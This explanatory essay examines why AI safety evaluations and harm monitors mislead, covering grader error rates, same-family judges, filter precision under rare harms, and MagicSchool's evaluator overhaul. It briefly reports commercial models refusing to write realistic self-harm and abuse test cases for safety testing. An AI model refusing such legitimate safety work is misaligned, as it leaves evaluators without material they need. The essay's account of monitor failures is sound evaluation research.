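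In a second audit, o3 no longer did better than the Claude 4 models. Claude Sonnet 4 both conducted and scored the conversations, using many short exchanges instead of a few long ones. Because the judge, the attacker and the type of conversation all changed together, the new judge may not have caused the different result. Still, the audit shows that a ranking can depend on the design of the evaluation even when the company, the models and the broad question are the same.

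The scoring method in the second audit also mixed frequency with severity. Claude flagged harmful outputs and rated each from 0 to 10, and Bowman and colleagues added up the ratings in each category of harm. Ten outputs rated 2 would therefore count as much as two outputs rated 10. A judge that flagged many borderline responses could raise a model's total without finding anything severe. The researchers say they remain uncertain about the precision and recall of their assessments.

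### System cards and changing graders

System cards compare new models with old ones, so changes in the tests or the graders can look like changes in the models. For this reason, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra warns against comparing its scores with those in earlier cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 added harder safeguard tests. A newer model can score lower on a harder test without being less safe, so a fair comparison requires running both models on the same test with the same grader.

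A shared grader solves only part of the problem, because its error rates may still differ between models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports a harmless response rate of 96.34 per cent, which means that 3.66 per cent of responses counted as harmful, compared with 2.54 per cent for Opus 4.8. False alarms therefore made up at most 3.66 per cent of all Opus 5 responses.

The published rate puts no similar limit on missed harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the grader raised no false alarms but missed 10 per cent of Opus 5's harmful responses and 40 per cent of Opus 4.8's. The true rates would be 3.66 / 0.9 = 4.1 per cent and 2.54 / 0.6 = 4.2 per cent, so Opus 5 would be slightly safer. Finding out whether anything like this happened would require labels for responses that the grader passed.

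The grader may also be closely related to the model it tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi described the model of that name as "mostly evaluated by Claude" and argued that formal tests no longer reveal much about the newest models. That description is a commentator's summary, not a measurement of bias, but a judge from the same family might miss the same kinds of harm as the model it tests. Higher average agreement with people would not rule this out.

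In its published guidance on designing evaluations, Anthropic recommends calibrating graders against labels from human experts, reporting the agreement, reading a sample of transcripts by hand and considering a different model as the grader. It also recommends testing a model in the setting to which the safety claim applies. For example, a test through an API may not show how a consumer chatbot behaves.

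A longer set of recommendations followed on 13 November 2026. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic as saying that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The company asks developers to define what they want to measure before testing, validate automatic graders against people, and report uncertainty. According to Business Standard, it also warns that judges may overlook harmful information, favour long responses or prefer models from the same company. For example, a judge may label a harmful response safe because it contains a warning.

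The apology tests by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant lend some support to the concern about warnings, but most of the judges they tested did not favour longer wording. A developer would therefore have to test a particular judge for length bias instead of assuming it exists or applying a standard correction.

Anthropic also criticises refusal rates as a measure of safety. A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score for refusing, although someone in crisis may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. The same model would fail every time on a metric that checks for such support. Correcting for false negative or false positive rates could not reconcile the two scores, because the metrics are based on different definitions of a good response.

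Anthropic recommends failing a model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in a conversation. This catches cases where a user approaches a harmful request gradually, as in Business Standard's example of someone who plans a romance scam while claiming to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. But if a grader assesses each turn separately, false alarms accumulate over the turns, as they do over repeated attacks, so a safe model looks worse in longer conversations.

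### Rare harms in filtering and monitoring

Benchmarks contain many harmful requests, but live traffic may contain very few harmful responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful and a filter has WildGuard's baseline error rates, an FNR of 0.02 and an FPR of 0.12. Among 100,000 responses, it would catch 98 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 11,988 safe ones. Its precision would be 98 / 12,086, or about 0.8 per cent, so a reviewer would read more than 120 safe responses for each harmful one.

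The table shows how precision changes with the rate of harm and the FPR, with the FNR fixed at 0.02.

| Share of responses that are harmful | FPR 12% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 7.6% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8.9% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 1.0% | 8.9% |

For the filter to reach 50 per cent precision, its false positive rate (FPR) must be about as low as the rate of harm. Catching more harmful outputs at the same FPR hardly improves precision. Even if the filter caught every harmful output, its precision at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent would still be about 0.8 per cent.

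An ordinary validation set is far too small to show that a filter meets this standard. If a metric raised no false alarms on 50 safe responses, its FPR could still be almost 6 per cent (the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent interval). Showing that the FPR is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 safe responses without a false alarm, and they would have to resemble the filter's actual traffic.

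The same errors make it hard to monitor trends. If the share of harmful responses doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the share that this filter flagged would rise only from 12.09 to 12.17 per cent. A small change in what users ask about could easily affect the flagged share more than that, so an operator who watched only the flagged share would be unlikely to notice the doubling.

Targets based on flags have a related weakness. One example of a measurable goal in Anthropic's developer documentation is that a content filter should flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of 10,000 outputs for toxicity. A filter with a false-positive rate of 12 per cent would flag about 1,200 of the outputs even if none were toxic, so no model could meet the target, while every model would meet it if the filter never flagged anything. The target is therefore meaningful only for a named version of a filter with known error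 rates.

A second metric can reduce false alarms by checking whatever the first one flags. If two metrics had the error rates above and made independent errors, requiring both to flag a response would lower the FPR to 0.12 × 0.12, or 1.4 per cent. With one harmful response in 1,000, precision would rise from 0.8 to 6.3 per cent, while the FNR would rise from 2 to 4 per cent. In practice, metrics share many errors, so a second one would usually help less.

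### MagicSchool's evaluators

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, got many false alarms from its own monitoring. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company adjusted 21 language-model evaluators. The evaluators send flagged responses to analysts, who decide whether the product needs to change. A separate moderation system blocks responses and alerts teachers.

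A second model re-examined about 140,000 failures from 2.5 million evaluations over six months and did not corroborate 94 per cent of them. Most of the failure verdicts were therefore not reproducible, although they were not necessarily wrong, since the second model could also make mistakes. On another occasion, a vendor upgraded the model behind the evaluator for factual accuracy, and the pass rate fell from 97 to 11 per cent in a day. The team had to investigate before it could confirm that only the measurement had changed.

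The team replaced single verdicts with panels of up to five runs of the same judge, in which a response fails only if every run fails it. It also chose a model for each evaluator from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Finally, it softened most of the written criteria, for example by telling the judge to pass a response if the violation was debatable. Under the old sycophancy criteria, a response could fail for containing three phrases of praise, even if the praise was specific and came with corrections. A phrase count alone is no longer enough to fail a response.

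Unlike a majority vote, the unanimity rule flags a response only when all five runs of the judge flag it. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless response on 30 per cent of runs, five independent runs will all flag it only 0.2 per cent of the time. If the judge makes the same mistake on 95 per cent of runs, all five will flag the response 77 per cent of the time. The rule also misses some harmful responses. If the judge catches a harmful response on 80 per cent of runs, the panel will fail to flag it about two thirds of the time. MagicSchool records such split verdicts in a separate, lower-priority channel.

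Rohlfs and colleagues tested the old and new versions of the metrics on the same 2,482 synthetic cases, so the difference in results comes entirely from the change in metrics.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with at least one flag | 2,086 (84%) | 72 (3%) |
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags confirmed as real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision per flag | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The improvement in precision is too large to seriously doubt, but its exact size is uncertain. The team checked the 88 later flags by hand but used both fixed rules and human assessment for the 4,002 earlier ones, and the rules may have dismissed some real failures. That could partly explain why the number of confirmed failures rose from 24 to 43 even though the criteria were generally more lenient. Another possible reason is that the team had made nine of the evaluators stricter about particular failures. The team tuned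 and tested the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases, so results on new cases could be worse. It also applied the three changes in different combinations and did not measure the effect of each one separately.

Most of the evaluators check for problems other than harm, such as shallow reasoning, weak arguments, poor prose style, mathematical mistakes and answers that stop abruptly. The published flag rates imply that the evaluators for shallow reasoning and AI-style writing produced 61 per cent of the original flags. The student-safety evaluator produced only about 35 flags before the changes and 6 afterwards.

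Most of the confirmed failures are also unrelated to harm, since 30 of the 43 were truncated or malformed responses. Apart from the two evaluators that flagged those responses, the other 19 had 13 confirmed failures among 58 flags, a precision of 22 per cent. (One table caption in the paper also describes the 20 flags for incomplete answers as confirmed failures, while the main text calls them false alarms. The main text must be right, because counting them would bring the total to at least 50.) The paper gives no separate precision for the evaluators that concern safety, so the figure of 49 per cent is not the precision of a harmfulness metric.

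To check that softer criteria did not make the evaluators miss serious failures, the team wrote or generated 570 severe cases, between 12 and 79 for each evaluator. Human reviewers kept only unambiguous violations. Commercial models refused to write realistic cases about self-harm, abuse and domestic violence, so staff wrote those with help from the open model WizardLM. The final evaluators caught all 570 cases. Before the changes, the weakest evaluator, which checked for mathematical errors, had caught 73 per cent of its cases.

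A perfect capture rate on so few cases leaves considerable uncertainty. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is 95.4 per cent for student safety, which had 79 cases, but only 73.5 per cent for an evaluator with 12. The team also deployed the most critical evaluators only if they caught every severe case, so their perfect scores partly reflect how they were selected. All the cases were synthetic, and some came from models that also serve as judges, which may detect failures more easily in text that resembles their own output.

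The severe cases do not measure how often the evaluators miss moderate or borderline harm, where the unanimity rule and the instruction to pass debatable cases are most likely to cause misses. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this risk because analysts' time is limited and other safeguards operate in real time. They say the same rule would be inappropriate for front-line moderation, where a missed response reaches a pupil.
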